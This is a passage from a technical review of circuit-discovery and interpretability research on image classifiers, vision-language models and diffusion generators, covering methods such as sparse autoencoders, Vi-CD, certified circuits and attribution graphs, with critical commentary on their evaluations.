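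The study covered 767 units in nine models, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. The models were trained on either about one million images or 400 million. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and they did no better on any other model than on GoogLeNet. They did slightly worse on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, although most differences between models were not statistically significant. Feature visualisations, one of the main tools in the *Distill* articles, helped participants less than photographs did in every model where the researchers tried both.

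Even 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the ones that activated a unit most and least in the whole dataset. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. A label based on a unit's strongest examples may therefore describe its normal behaviour poorly. *Curve Detectors* had examined its neurons across their full range of activation, but this meant sorting 800 photographs by hand for a single neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that running even their own short test on all of GoogLeNet's units, roughly 7,000 by their count, would cost about $25,000.

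The study assumes that each unit corresponds to one feature. If features are instead spread over many units, low scores mean that single units are a poor choice of what to analyze, not that the models lack interpretable features.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which had already worked on language models, to the network's first five layers. The ten curve neurons left gaps between the orientations they covered. *Curve Detectors* had suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, helped to fill these gaps. The autoencoders found additional curve features at several of the missing orientations, spread over combinations of neurons. Looking only at single neurons had therefore missed some members of even the network's best-studied family.

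One of the double curve neurons split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger, as expected if the neuron had been storing two separate features. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples, but does not measure how often neurons split this cleanly.

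In principle, such features can replace neurons in a circuit and keep its generality. If *W* holds the weights between two layers, the connection between two neurons is one entry of *W*. For features that are directions *n*₁ and *n*₂, *Zoom In* defines the connection as

weight = n₁ W n₂ᵀ

which is also the same for every image. But Gorton's study is about features and doesn't read circuits from these weights. It also found that many features are spread over several of the parallel branches into which InceptionV1 divides its later layers, so their circuits would involve more of the network than those of single neurons.

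Bozoukov applied sparse autoencoders to five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and described one small circuit. Separate features for left-facing and right-facing animals feed a feature for animal faces, which feeds features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. This resembles the dog-head circuit of 2020, in which orientation-specific detectors also feed a general one. Bozoukov also describes a way to find connections without the weight formula, by ablating the activation most closely related to a feature and looking for the largest change in the next layer. Connections found this way depend on the images used. One circuit is not enough to show how much of these layers autoencoders make readable.

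Results for newer vision networks are mixed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the last stage of a ConvNeXt network that recognises aircraft. Some features were interpretable, but others still responded to unrelated things. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) labelled 6,600 features by hand across all layers of three vision transformers. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated features more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

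Kim and colleagues also found curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each responds to one angle, and together they cover the full circle. This is better evidence for the third claim in *Zoom In* than the 2020 paper contained, but it supports only the part about features, not the part about circuits. A vision transformer builds its curve detectors with attention, so there is no fixed grid of weights to compare with InceptionV1's. Kim and colleagues connect features between layers by estimating the features' effects from gradients, using the activations on particular images.

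## Automated circuit discovery in image classifiers

Working out InceptionV1's curve circuit by hand took months, and a vision transformer has no fixed grid of weights to read. Most later researchers have therefore automated the search. Instead of starting from the weights, their programs measure which parts of a network matter while it processes particular images, so the resulting circuit holds only for those images. It may cover a single photograph, one concept such as "wheel", or one class (a category the network can give as its answer) such as "zebra".

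### Early methods

Rajaram and colleagues (2024) start from a few images that share a concept and find one circuit for all of them. They score each connection between neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying activations by gradients. The Visual Concept Connectome (Kowal and colleagues, 2024) covers one class. It represents the concepts in each layer as directions that span many neurons, and measures how strongly concepts in different layers are connected. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) object that these directions don't match particular parts of the network, which makes it hard to find where a concept arises.

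PURE (Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) separates the meanings of a polysemantic neuron by finding a different circuit for each concept. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) search vision transformers for influential neuron paths, which are sequences of neurons whose joint activity drives a prediction.

### One circuit for each concept in a photograph

Kwon and colleagues look for many concepts in one photograph, the query image, and build a separate circuit for each. Their nodes are single channels in convolutional networks and single MLP neurons in transformers. The search runs forwards through the network:

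1. It picks as starting points the neurons whose activation on the query image ranks in the top 1 per cent across the dataset.
2. It sets one of these neurons to zero and records how far each neuron in the next layer falls. Each fall, divided by the sum of all the falls, is a neuron sensitivity score. Neurons that rise score zero.
3. It takes the images that activate the starting neuron most strongly and counts how many of them are also among the top images for the later neuron. This share is the semantic flow score.
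4. It connects the two neurons if both scores are high enough, and repeats the process from each newly connected neuron until it finds no more connections.

Suppose zeroing a neuron lowers three neurons in the next layer by 3, 1 and 1, so their sensitivity scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If 4 of the starting neuron's 10 top images are also top images for the first of the three, the semantic flow score for that pair is 0.4. A pair counts as connected only if its sensitivity score is exceptionally high compared with the rest and its semantic flow score is above the layer's average. The sensitivity score depends on the query image, but the semantic flow score comes from the whole dataset.

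The search found 17 circuits in ResNet50, a convolutional network, for a photograph of a scoreboard, including circuits for the sky in the background, flags and a clock. Because the search starts from active neurons rather than the network's answer, it can find concepts that did not contribute to the classification.

As a test, Kwon and colleagues set all of the circuits' neurons to zero and averaged the network's logits over 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared the results with those from zeroing the same number of neurons chosen at random, or only from outside the circuits.

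| Network | No neurons zeroed | Random neurons | Neurons in the circuits | Neurons outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly matter more than other neurons, although the difference is much smaller in MobileNetV3. These figures are logits, so they don't measure how often the network's answer changed. Part of the difference is expected, because the search starts from unusually active neurons, and zeroing those removes more than zeroing less active ones.

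The researchers tested the connections separately in the last block of ResNet50. Removing the highest-scoring ones first made performance worse, and adding them back improved it. Rajaram and colleagues' method ranked connections slightly better on this test, but it produces only one circuit for all the concepts. In a study with 33 participants, 70 per cent agreed that the new circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome did.

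The circuits can also help explain a mistake. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit whose neurons respond to soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations in a circuit for features of the dog.

### Circuits of sparse features

Kim and colleagues also trace a circuit for each image, but their nodes are the sparse-autoencoder features that they labelled in vision transformers. They start with the final-layer features that matter most to the class score. They then work backwards, choosing in each layer the features with the strongest edges to those already selected. The strength of an edge from feature u to a later feature d is

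edge = (slope of the class score in d) × (slope of d in u) × (activation of u − its median)

where the median is taken over the dataset. To keep the circuit readable, the researchers average each feature over all the patches. The circuit shows which features interacted, but not where in the picture they did so.

They compared versions of the method on 1,500 images, measuring the share of the class score that the circuit preserved, averaged over circuit sizes. In a standard vision transformer, choosing features by their total effect on everything downstream preserved 64.9 per cent. Choosing them by their edges to features already in the circuit raised this to 74.2 per cent, and also correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers, raised it to 94.1 per cent. Circuits built from neurons instead of features reached only 61.4 per cent with the same improvements. When the researchers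 switched off the circuit's features in one layer, its features in later layers fell by 54.5 per cent on average, against 35.6 per cent in a random circuit, so the circuit captures some of the intermediate steps as well as the output.

Kim and colleagues labelled their features by hand. In *Inside the Visual Mind*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) automate this step with a toolbox called ViSAE. They train sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a vision transformer that learned to match images with captions. ViSAE names each feature after the closest entry in a list of 16,000 concepts, which range from colours and edges to objects and actions. The researchers also collected 64,000 images to go with the list.

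To trace one image, the program sets a concept's activation to zero in one layer and rebuilds that layer's output without it. It then runs the next block on the result and measures how much each concept's activation falls there. It uses these falls as the edges between concepts. For a photograph of a school bus, the early layers contain colours such as "yellow", a middle layer contains "vehicle", "sign" and "lights", and a later layer contains "bus", "school" and "flashing lights".

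The researchers also edited concepts to correct mistakes. The model classified one photograph of a waterbird against a land background as a landbird, with 54 per cent confidence. Setting "tree" and "rock" to zero changed the answer to "waterbird", with 89 per cent confidence. *Inside the Visual Mind* reports that editing concepts improved accuracy by 48.2 per cent on the worst-performing group in a dataset built around such misleading backgrounds. These edits show that the concepts affect the answer but do not test the edges. The labels also depend on the list of concepts. Kim and colleagues object that naming features this way misses subtle ones that no entry describes, such as the narrow space between two objects.

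### Removing an object from a picture

Activation patching, the standard test for circuits in language models, needs a corrupted input that differs from the clean one only in what the researcher wants to study. In a sentence, the researcher can replace "Mary" with "John" and still have ordinary English. Images have no equivalent swap. A 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 16-by-16-pixel patches has 196 patches, so removing an object that fills a quarter of the image changes about 49 of them at once. Painting the object grey would leave an unnatural image, and the network might respond to the grey shape rather than to the object's absence.

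*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images from a dataset called ForAug. ForAug's makers cut the object out of each photograph and used an image model to fill the hole with plausible background, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged.

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs, so connections that carry information about the background tend to drop out of the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues want this, because they are looking for the pathway that recognises the object. But if a network wrongly relied on the surrounding water to help it recognise boats, its "boat" circuit would not show this. The filled-in area must also look convincing, since a leftover shadow or outline would affect the comparison.

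### A circuit for each class

Żukowska and colleagues' method, Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), adapts ACDC to vision transformers. The nodes in its circuits are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the routes between them through the residual stream. Each circuit is for one class, and the researchers find it using 128 correctly classified images of that class.

In a full graph, each head can send information to every head in every later layer. Vi-CD gives the heads in a layer one shared input node but keeps their outputs separate. Its list of permitted edges gives 2,041 edges for a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. The count for GPT-2 small, which has the same layout, is 32,491 because it treats the three inputs to each head separately. Having fewer edges makes it practical to test every one, but the circuit can no longer show which heads in a layer used the information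 they received.

The program removes edges one at a time. The input to any part v is then

input to v = sum of clean outputs along edges in the circuit + sum of corrupted outputs along removed edges

As in ACDC, the method drops an edge if removing it hardly changes the score, which here is the target class's logit. Żukowska and colleagues then judge the circuit by its accuracy rather than by the logit. The selection and the evaluation are not fully independent, though, because the researchers set the cutoff for dropping edges in each class so that the circuit would keep more than 80 per cent of the model's performance.

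They tested Vi-CD on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The comparison methods were edge attribution patching (EAP), its more accurate variant EAP-IG, and random removal of edges:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Vi-CD | Near-perfect accuracy on ViT-B with under 10 per cent of the edges; high accuracy on OpenCLIP with similarly sparse circuits |
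| EAP-IG | About ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy |
| EAP | Close to random removal on ViT-B at every size |
| Random removal | The lower bound for the comparison |

Ten per cent of 2,041 edges is about 200. EAP-IG's results were similar whether it averaged gradients over 3, 5 or 10 points. Vi-CD may do better partly because the gradient methods rely on the noisy gradients that Kim and colleagues describe. Their correction considerably improved circuits in similar models, so applying it to EAP-IG might narrow the gap. Vi-CD is slower than either gradient method because it has to patch each edge at least once.

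The article also doesn't make clear how many classes the comparison covers. It mentions circuits for every ImageNet class but lists cutoffs for only 20, and its appendix refers to the ten in Imagenette, an easy subset of ImageNet.

The accuracy test is also weak because it uses only images of the target class. A circuit that pushed every image towards "zebra" would score well on zebras. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes. The merged circuits could tell images of the two classes apart without further training, which a circuit that always gave the same answer could not do.

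### Correcting errors caused by text

CLIP models can mistake a written word for the object it names. This allows a typographic attack, in which someone adds text to an image to change the model's answer. In Żukowska and colleagues' tests on OpenCLIP, adding "orange" in large letters succeeded on 56.5 per cent of images, but adding "bannister" succeeded on only 0.5 per cent. The researchers chose 13 effective words and found a circuit for each, using the image with text as the clean input and the same image without text as the corrupted one. Each circuit therefore contains the edges that carry the effect of the text.

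They then weakened that effect without removing the edges entirely. For each sending part of the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs with and without text. This gives a direction v. During later runs, they changed the part's output h to

h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / (v · v)

and α sets the strength. Suppose h is (3, 4) and v is (2, 0). Then c is 6/4, or 1.5, and at full strength (α = 1) the output becomes (0, 4). If h were (−3, 4), c would be negative and the output would stay the same.

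| Text added | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The large fall in attack success partly reflects the researchers' choice to report results at the strength that cuts it by 90 per cent. The last two columns are more informative. The correction recovers much of the accuracy lost to the text and lowers accuracy only slightly on ordinary images, except when the text runs along the border. Steering the same number of random edges reduced attack success much less, and steering edges from outside the circuit sometimes increased it.

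The evidence from a second benchmark is weaker. The model had to match photographs with captions, some of which had been altered by adding words for dangerous things such as weapons. Steering along circuits for three kinds of gun reduced the rate at which the model chose the altered captions from 11.68 per cent to about 5 per cent. Steering along random edges reduced it to about 9 per cent, so roughly 40 per cent of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

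### How stable class circuits are

Circuits for similar classes overlap more than circuits for unrelated ones. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shares more edges with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers. The revolver circuit most resembles the circuits for rifles. These differences mean little unless circuits for the same class resemble each other even more closely. Żukowska and colleagues checked this by finding 20 circuits for each class, each from a different set of 128 images.

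Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60% to 80% of their combined edges. For example, two circuits of 200 edges each with a 70% overlap have about 165 edges in common. Circuits for different classes overlapped clearly less. Circuits became more consistent as the number of images rose from 8 to 128. Edges leading from attention heads were the least stable.

Żukowska and colleagues think the model contains several partly interchangeable pathways for the same class, and a search finds one of many possible circuits. This is plausible, since language models also have backup components. But small differences between image sets can also change whether the program keeps a borderline edge, and each such choice affects the edges it tests next.

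*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against part of this instability. Its procedure works with any search method and, for images, also produces one circuit per class. It makes 1,000 random versions of the example set, leaving out each image with a probability of 0.6, and extracts a circuit from each version. It keeps a neuron only if it can establish, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the neuron would appear in more than 95 per cent of such circuits.

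The guarantee covers a limited number of changes to the example set, where a change means adding, removing or replacing one image. Write p for the probability of leaving an image out and τ for the required share of circuits. The number of changes covered is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Each image is left out of 60 per cent of the versions, so changing one can alter at most 40 per cent of the circuits. A neuron that appeared in 95 per cent of them would still appear in at least 55 per cent, a majority. Changing two images could alter 64 per cent of the circuits and reduce the neuron's share to 31 per cent. A guarantee against more changes requires leaving out more images, which harms the search when there are few examples.

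The procedure often removes neurons that respond to things merely seen alongside the object. For "digital watch", it kept neurons for watch faces and dials but dropped ones for hands and wrists. On 100 ImageNet classes, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 had 95 per cent accuracy with about a third of the neurons. At their best-performing size, the ordinary circuits had 83 per cent accuracy with 70 per cent of the neurons.

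However, the full network's accuracy was only 78 per cent. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, it was 7 per cent, while the certified circuits reached 94 per cent. As with Vi-CD, the researchers tested each circuit only on its own class, and a circuit biased towards that class can score higher than the full network. The scores therefore show that the circuit is enough to produce the class label, but not that the full network recognises the class in the same way. The guarantee doesn't settle this either, because it covers only whether the same neurons would be selected again.

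### Whether Vi-CD was the first

Żukowska and colleagues say that earlier circuits in vision models consisted only of neurons or features, and that theirs are the first edge-based circuits in vision transformers. Several of the methods above also draw connections, but they obtain them in different ways:

| Method | Scope | Nodes | Source of the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Concept Connectome | One class | Concept directions | Measured links between concepts in different layers |
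| Kwon and colleagues | One concept in one or more images | Neurons | Effect of zeroing a neuron, plus shared top images |
| Kim and colleagues | One image | Sparse features | Corrected gradients |
| Li and colleagues | One image | Named sparse features | Effect of zeroing a feature |
| Anani and colleagues, for images | One class | Neurons | All connections between the selected neurons |
| Żukowska and colleagues | One class | Heads and MLP blocks | Patching each edge separately |

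The broad version of the claim is wrong. In 2025, Kwon and colleagues had already scored connections between neurons in vision transformers, and Kim and colleagues had used edges to choose the features in their circuits, a procedure they called edge-based. Żukowska and colleagues cite neither paper. *Prisma* (2025), the toolkit they adapted for their baselines, also mentions earlier work on automated circuit discovery in vision transformers.

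Among these methods, only Vi-CD tests each connection between a vision transformer's heads and MLP blocks by patching it. Its circuit is a set of edges, and the program can cut one edge while leaving the parts at both ends active. By contrast, Kwon and colleagues' sensitivity score comes from silencing a whole neuron, and Kim and colleagues use edge scores to decide which features to keep. But Vi-CD's nodes are whole heads and blocks without labels, so its circuits show the route that information takes but not what the information is. Żukowska and colleagues suggest finding the most informative neurons along each edge as a next step.

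## Tracing in vision-language models and image generators

A vision-language model takes pictures as well as text and replies in text. In most of these models, an image encoder (usually a vision transformer) converts the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes them together with the prompt's tokens. Tracing is fairly easy to extend to this design, because a graph can start from image vectors as it does from word embeddings. Extending it to image generators, which turn text into pictures, requires bigger changes to the method.

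### Graphs that start from a picture

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues studied Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Its image encoder divides a picture into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 vectors, called image tokens. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLP blocks on plain text, captioned photographs and questions about images. At each token, a transcoder keeps its 48 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 chips.

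The graphs cover only the language model, so they start from the image tokens and leave out the encoder's computation. Yang and colleagues show that computation only through heat maps of the regions each image token draws on, and they acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant part of the picture. The rest of the procedure is the same as for text, including the frozen attention patterns, so each graph applies only to one picture and one prompt. A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100, far longer than Hanna and Ameisen's text graphs took.

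The paper describes circuits for five pictures: Mars, Earth, a sea otter, a written sum and a six-fingered hand. In the Mars graph, visual features for planets in general lead to more specific ones, then to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. Such joint features appeared only from about layer 20. The planet features also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. The sea otter picture activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar to sea otters. The researchers take these associations as evidence that the language model keeps a partly separate visual representation until its later layers.

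The sum was a picture of 1 + 2. In the lower layers, the image tokens activated features for numerals, such as one for numbers from 0 to 5. Other features in the graph respond to groups of three objects and to the area around the 3 on a chart's axis. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model does part of the calculation with visual features, but their evidence is thin. They also found features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers and suggested that these perform the addition, but did not analyse them further. They concede that in such tasks they have difficulty telling whether a feature helps compute the answer or only represents it.

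The model answered 5 when given the picture of the hand and the text "The number of fingers in the image is". It rated 6 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph runs from the image tokens to a visual feature for a hand together with the number five, and then to the answer. The graph contains no feature for six or for six objects, so the model seems to have recognised a hand and recalled the usual number of fingers instead of counting.

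Either the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger clearly or the language model ignored it. Yang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because the model has features for counting groups of three. But the graph can't show which is right, since it starts from the encoder's output. The absence of a "six" feature is weak evidence, because attribution graphs leave out features that something else has switched off.

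In the clearest test, Yang and colleagues used a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found in the graph for a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to match Earth. The experiment resembles Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas features for California ones, but it differs in two important ways. Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, so the results are only indirect evidence of what Gemma does. They also judged the effects by inspection and report no success rate.

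### Why image features cost more to label

Researchers label a feature from examples of what activates it. In text, one token and the words around it are often enough for a useful example, so a paragraph of a few hundred tokens can supply hundreds. Gemma-3-4B always turns a picture into 256 image tokens, but most pictures are too simple for each token to reveal something new. According to Yang and colleagues, in a bad case, all 256 may reveal no more than a single text token.

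Their labelling set contained 28,000 images, which produce about 7.2 million image tokens. In that worst case, these tokens would give the researchers only as much information as 28,000 text tokens, roughly the length of one or two long magazine articles. The researchers would still have to run the encoder on every image and the language model on all 7.2 million tokens.

Image tokens are also harder to interpret than text tokens. When a text token activates a feature, the researchers can read the word, but an image token is a vector that may draw on several parts of the picture. They therefore needed the encoder's heat maps, which took two hours to compute and about two terabytes to store. Many visual features were also near-duplicates, so there were more to inspect.

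Finding examples for the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on an H100. Yang and colleagues therefore labelled features only after they appeared in a graph, instead of labelling all of them once. They also added 20 to 100 pictures related to the one they were tracing, such as 30 sea otters, and found the features much easier to interpret. However, someone who saw a feature for wet fur mostly on pictures of sea otters could mistake it for a feature for sea otters.

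### Which parts of the picture matter

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used their own transcoders on the same model to find which parts of a photograph led it to write a particular word in a caption. To score each patch, they multiplied the activation of each feature active on it by that feature's direct influence on the word's logit, then added up the results over all features and layers. They then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how far the word's probability fell and how uncertain the model became.

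They did the same with sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs. In the examples they show, the patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better, and removing them had a larger effect. The paper gives no average over many photographs, so we can't tell from the examples how often transcoders do better.

The reason for the difference is also unclear. The transcoders and the autoencoders both rebuild the output of the same MLP blocks, and both miss about 5 per cent of its variance. If the score adds up every feature on a patch, the two totals should differ only through these errors and a constant term. Transcoders are better for following one feature to the next, but that does not matter here because this test adds the features together.

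As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that do not depend on them, such as "What is the capital of France?". Removing the top patches changed almost nothing, but removing any ten patches would probably have had the same result, because the model does not need the photograph. The graphs for these questions are better evidence, since they show very few connections from the image to the answer.

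### A classifier for hallucinations

Damianos and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph reveals a hallucination, meaning an answer that the image does not support. They took 150 answers from Gemma, of which GPT-5 had labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct, and reduced each graph to five numbers: the length of its paths, how many layers they crossed, how much of the token sequence they crossed, how evenly activity was spread over the features, and the strongest feature's share of that activity. The differences were small; for example, the strongest feature had 5.3 per cent of the activity in hallucinated answers and 5.0 per cent in correct ones.

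A classifier trained on these numbers reached an AUROC of 0.68, so it would rank a random hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one 68 per cent of the time.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, its average success rate on hallucinated and correct answers, was 60 per cent. That is a weak signal for judging a single answer. Suppose the classifier were right 60 per cent of the time on each kind, and 50 of every 1,000 answers were hallucinated. It would catch 30 of the hallucinations and miss 20. It would also flag 380 of the 950 correct answers, so only about 7 per cent of its warnings would be justified.

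The score is uncertain because the test used only 150 answers. The study's random classifier scored 0.55, although random guessing should average 0.50. Unlike Zhao and colleagues in their test on reasoning errors, Damianos and colleagues did not compare the graphs with simpler signals, such as the model's confidence in its answer. They call their result preliminary and don't claim that it competes with other hallucination detectors.

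### The same task in text and in pictures

Single pictures cannot show whether a model generally handles images and text with the same parts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, approached this question with task circuits. They wrote matched text and image versions of five tasks:

- counting objects
- arithmetic with two numbers
- naming the colour of an object from its place in a row
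- recalling a fact about a person or landmark
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

In the counting task, for example, the model receives either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the same objects, followed by the same question. The researchers extracted one circuit for each version in each of three models (Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B). The parts of a circuit were attention heads and MLP neurons at particular token positions, selected with integrated gradients and the usual 80 per cent threshold. On average, the text circuits contained 7 per cent of the model's parts and the image circuits 15 per cent.

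They then split each circuit into a part for the data (the picture or its text equivalent), a part for the question and a part for the last token, where the model produces its answer. They measured how much the text and image circuits overlapped, on a scale from 0 per cent (the overlap of random circuits) to 100 per cent (identical circuits). They also swapped one part at a time between the two circuits.

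| Part of the circuit | Average overlap | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Close to 0% | As bad as using random components |
| Question | 12% | Small |
| Last token | 38% | Small |

The last column describes faithfulness, measured by how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure how the exchange affected accuracy.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model processes pictures and text differently but handles the question and the answer in equivalent ways, through different components. The claim about pictures and text is well supported, because a part that can't be exchanged must be doing something different. The claim about the question and the answer is less certain. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits vary a good deal even between prompts of one task, so two circuits extracted for the same version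 of a task might also overlap little. Nikankin and colleagues compared their circuits with random ones but not with a second circuit for the same version, so the low overlap for the question could partly be noise. That would also explain why exchanging those parts did so little harm.

The models usually did worse on pictures than on text. Gemma-3-12B counted correctly on 89.3 per cent of the text prompts and 73.4 per cent of the pictures. Nikankin and colleagues found that image tokens come to resemble the matching text tokens as they pass through the layers, but often only after the model has already used them to process later parts of the prompt. They therefore ran the model once, then ran it again with the image tokens' activations from a later layer copied into an earlier one. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap.

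The gain varied from 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen to 17.8 for sentiment in Pixtral. The researchers report the best of many layer combinations, which probably overstates the gain. But the same method usually helped less on text, where the activations need no such alignment, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

### Pictures made in several steps

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and running the same network several times. Each run, called a denoising step, removes part of the noise. Work on circuits in diffusion models predates *DifFRACT*, but *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) still described mechanistic analysis of them as at an early stage.

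Some of this research looks for circuits that perform a particular task. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained their own models to draw two objects in a requested arrangement. All the models learned the task almost perfectly, but their circuits depended on how the text was encoded. When each word had a random vector, one attention head read the spatial relation and another read the properties of the individual objects. When a pretrained text encoder had already combined information from different words, the model read both kinds of information from a single token.

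*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies attribution graphs to FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that needs only four steps. In the model's first 19 blocks, text and image have separate MLPs and affect each other only through attention. The researchers trained separate transcoders for text and image in 16 of these blocks. The graphs leave out the other three blocks and the 38 later ones, which process text and image together.

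The network's activations differ from one denoising step to the next, so each transcoder also receives the step as an input. Without it, a text transcoder in one layer made about twice the error, and one in another layer needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features. The step input hardly helped the image transcoders. The researchers also need a new graph for each step, because the attention patterns and activations they freeze are specific to one step.

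A language model's graph ends at the logit of the next token, but an image generator has no comparable single output. Mazur and colleagues instead trace one feature at one position and one step, such as a feature for cat's eyes on one patch. They state that such a graph does not explain a whole picture. It is narrower than a language model's graph, which explains one complete output token. Building one graph for the image generator took about 40 minutes on an H100.

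The researchers built graphs for 20 features at each of the four steps. On average, text nodes supplied 89.9 per cent of the attribution at the first step and 5.4 per cent at the last. To test this pattern, they suppressed the text features for "cat" while the model generated 36 pictures of cats. This removed the cat from 72 per cent of the pictures when done during the first two steps, and from none when done during the last two.

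Other researchers had already found by different methods that text matters mostly in the early steps. Each graph starts from the partly denoised image that the previous step produced, so the text's earlier contributions count as image input. The 5 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the prompt's total contribution to the final picture. FLUX.1 dev showed a similar shift. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text kept more influence and still accounted for 36 per cent of the attribution at the last step.

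### How well the diffusion graphs held up

With all 32 transcoders and no error terms, the model produced pictures with the same overall composition, but details such as textures and small objects changed. Before conversion to pixels, the final outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. In the pruned graphs for image features, other features accounted for 46 per cent of the traced input and error nodes for 30 per cent. In the graphs for text features, other features accounted for 84 per cent, so the method works much better on the text side of the model.

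Mazur and colleagues also compared the graphs with ablations in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.66 or 0.69, depending on how many nodes they expanded, close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found for a language model.

The researchers ran ten intervention experiments in which annotators labelled pictures without knowing which change had produced them. The most informative experiment used objects that the model colours red even when the prompt asks for another colour, such as a white stop sign. In the graph, features for "stop sign" activate a feature for red, while features for "white" inhibit it. The researchers suppressed the red feature either alone or with three text features. They chose these three either from the graph or by a simpler rule, which selected the features most often active together with the red one. Each row below covers eight prompts with 30 pictures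 each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Using the graph did not produce the requested colour significantly more often than using the simpler rule. It destroyed the object less often, but when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, this difference shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. The graph's advantage was larger in the other two generators, where only that vision-language model labelled the pictures. In the first version of the paper, Mazur and colleagues called their interventions "substantially more precise and effective" than steering with sparse autoencoders. In the revised version,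 they drop this claim and acknowledge that they did not test separate autoencoder methods.

The interventions were also extreme. In the colour experiment, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80, far outside its normal range. They chose their cases after looking at about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, keeping the graphs that suggested something to test. But the three features came from one graph and still worked on most of the eight prompts, so a graph for one input can identify features that matter on others.

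Given the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX usually drew a cat. Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that were active on the word "without", so the text side of the model had represented the negation. Amplifying these features only raised the share of pictures without a cat from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent, while suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. They conclude that the information about emptiness does not reach the image side, but their graphs cannot show why, because the graphs hold the attention between the two sides fixed.

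## Tools, benchmarks and published work for text and for images

Circuit analysis began with images, in *Zoom In* and the other *Distill* articles, but most of the methods that researchers now use to trace image models were first built for text. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, causal tracing tools made for language models reached vision-language models later, and video models only recently. Developers publish lists of the models their software supports, which makes the difference in ready-made tools for text and images easy to measure.

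### What a researcher can download

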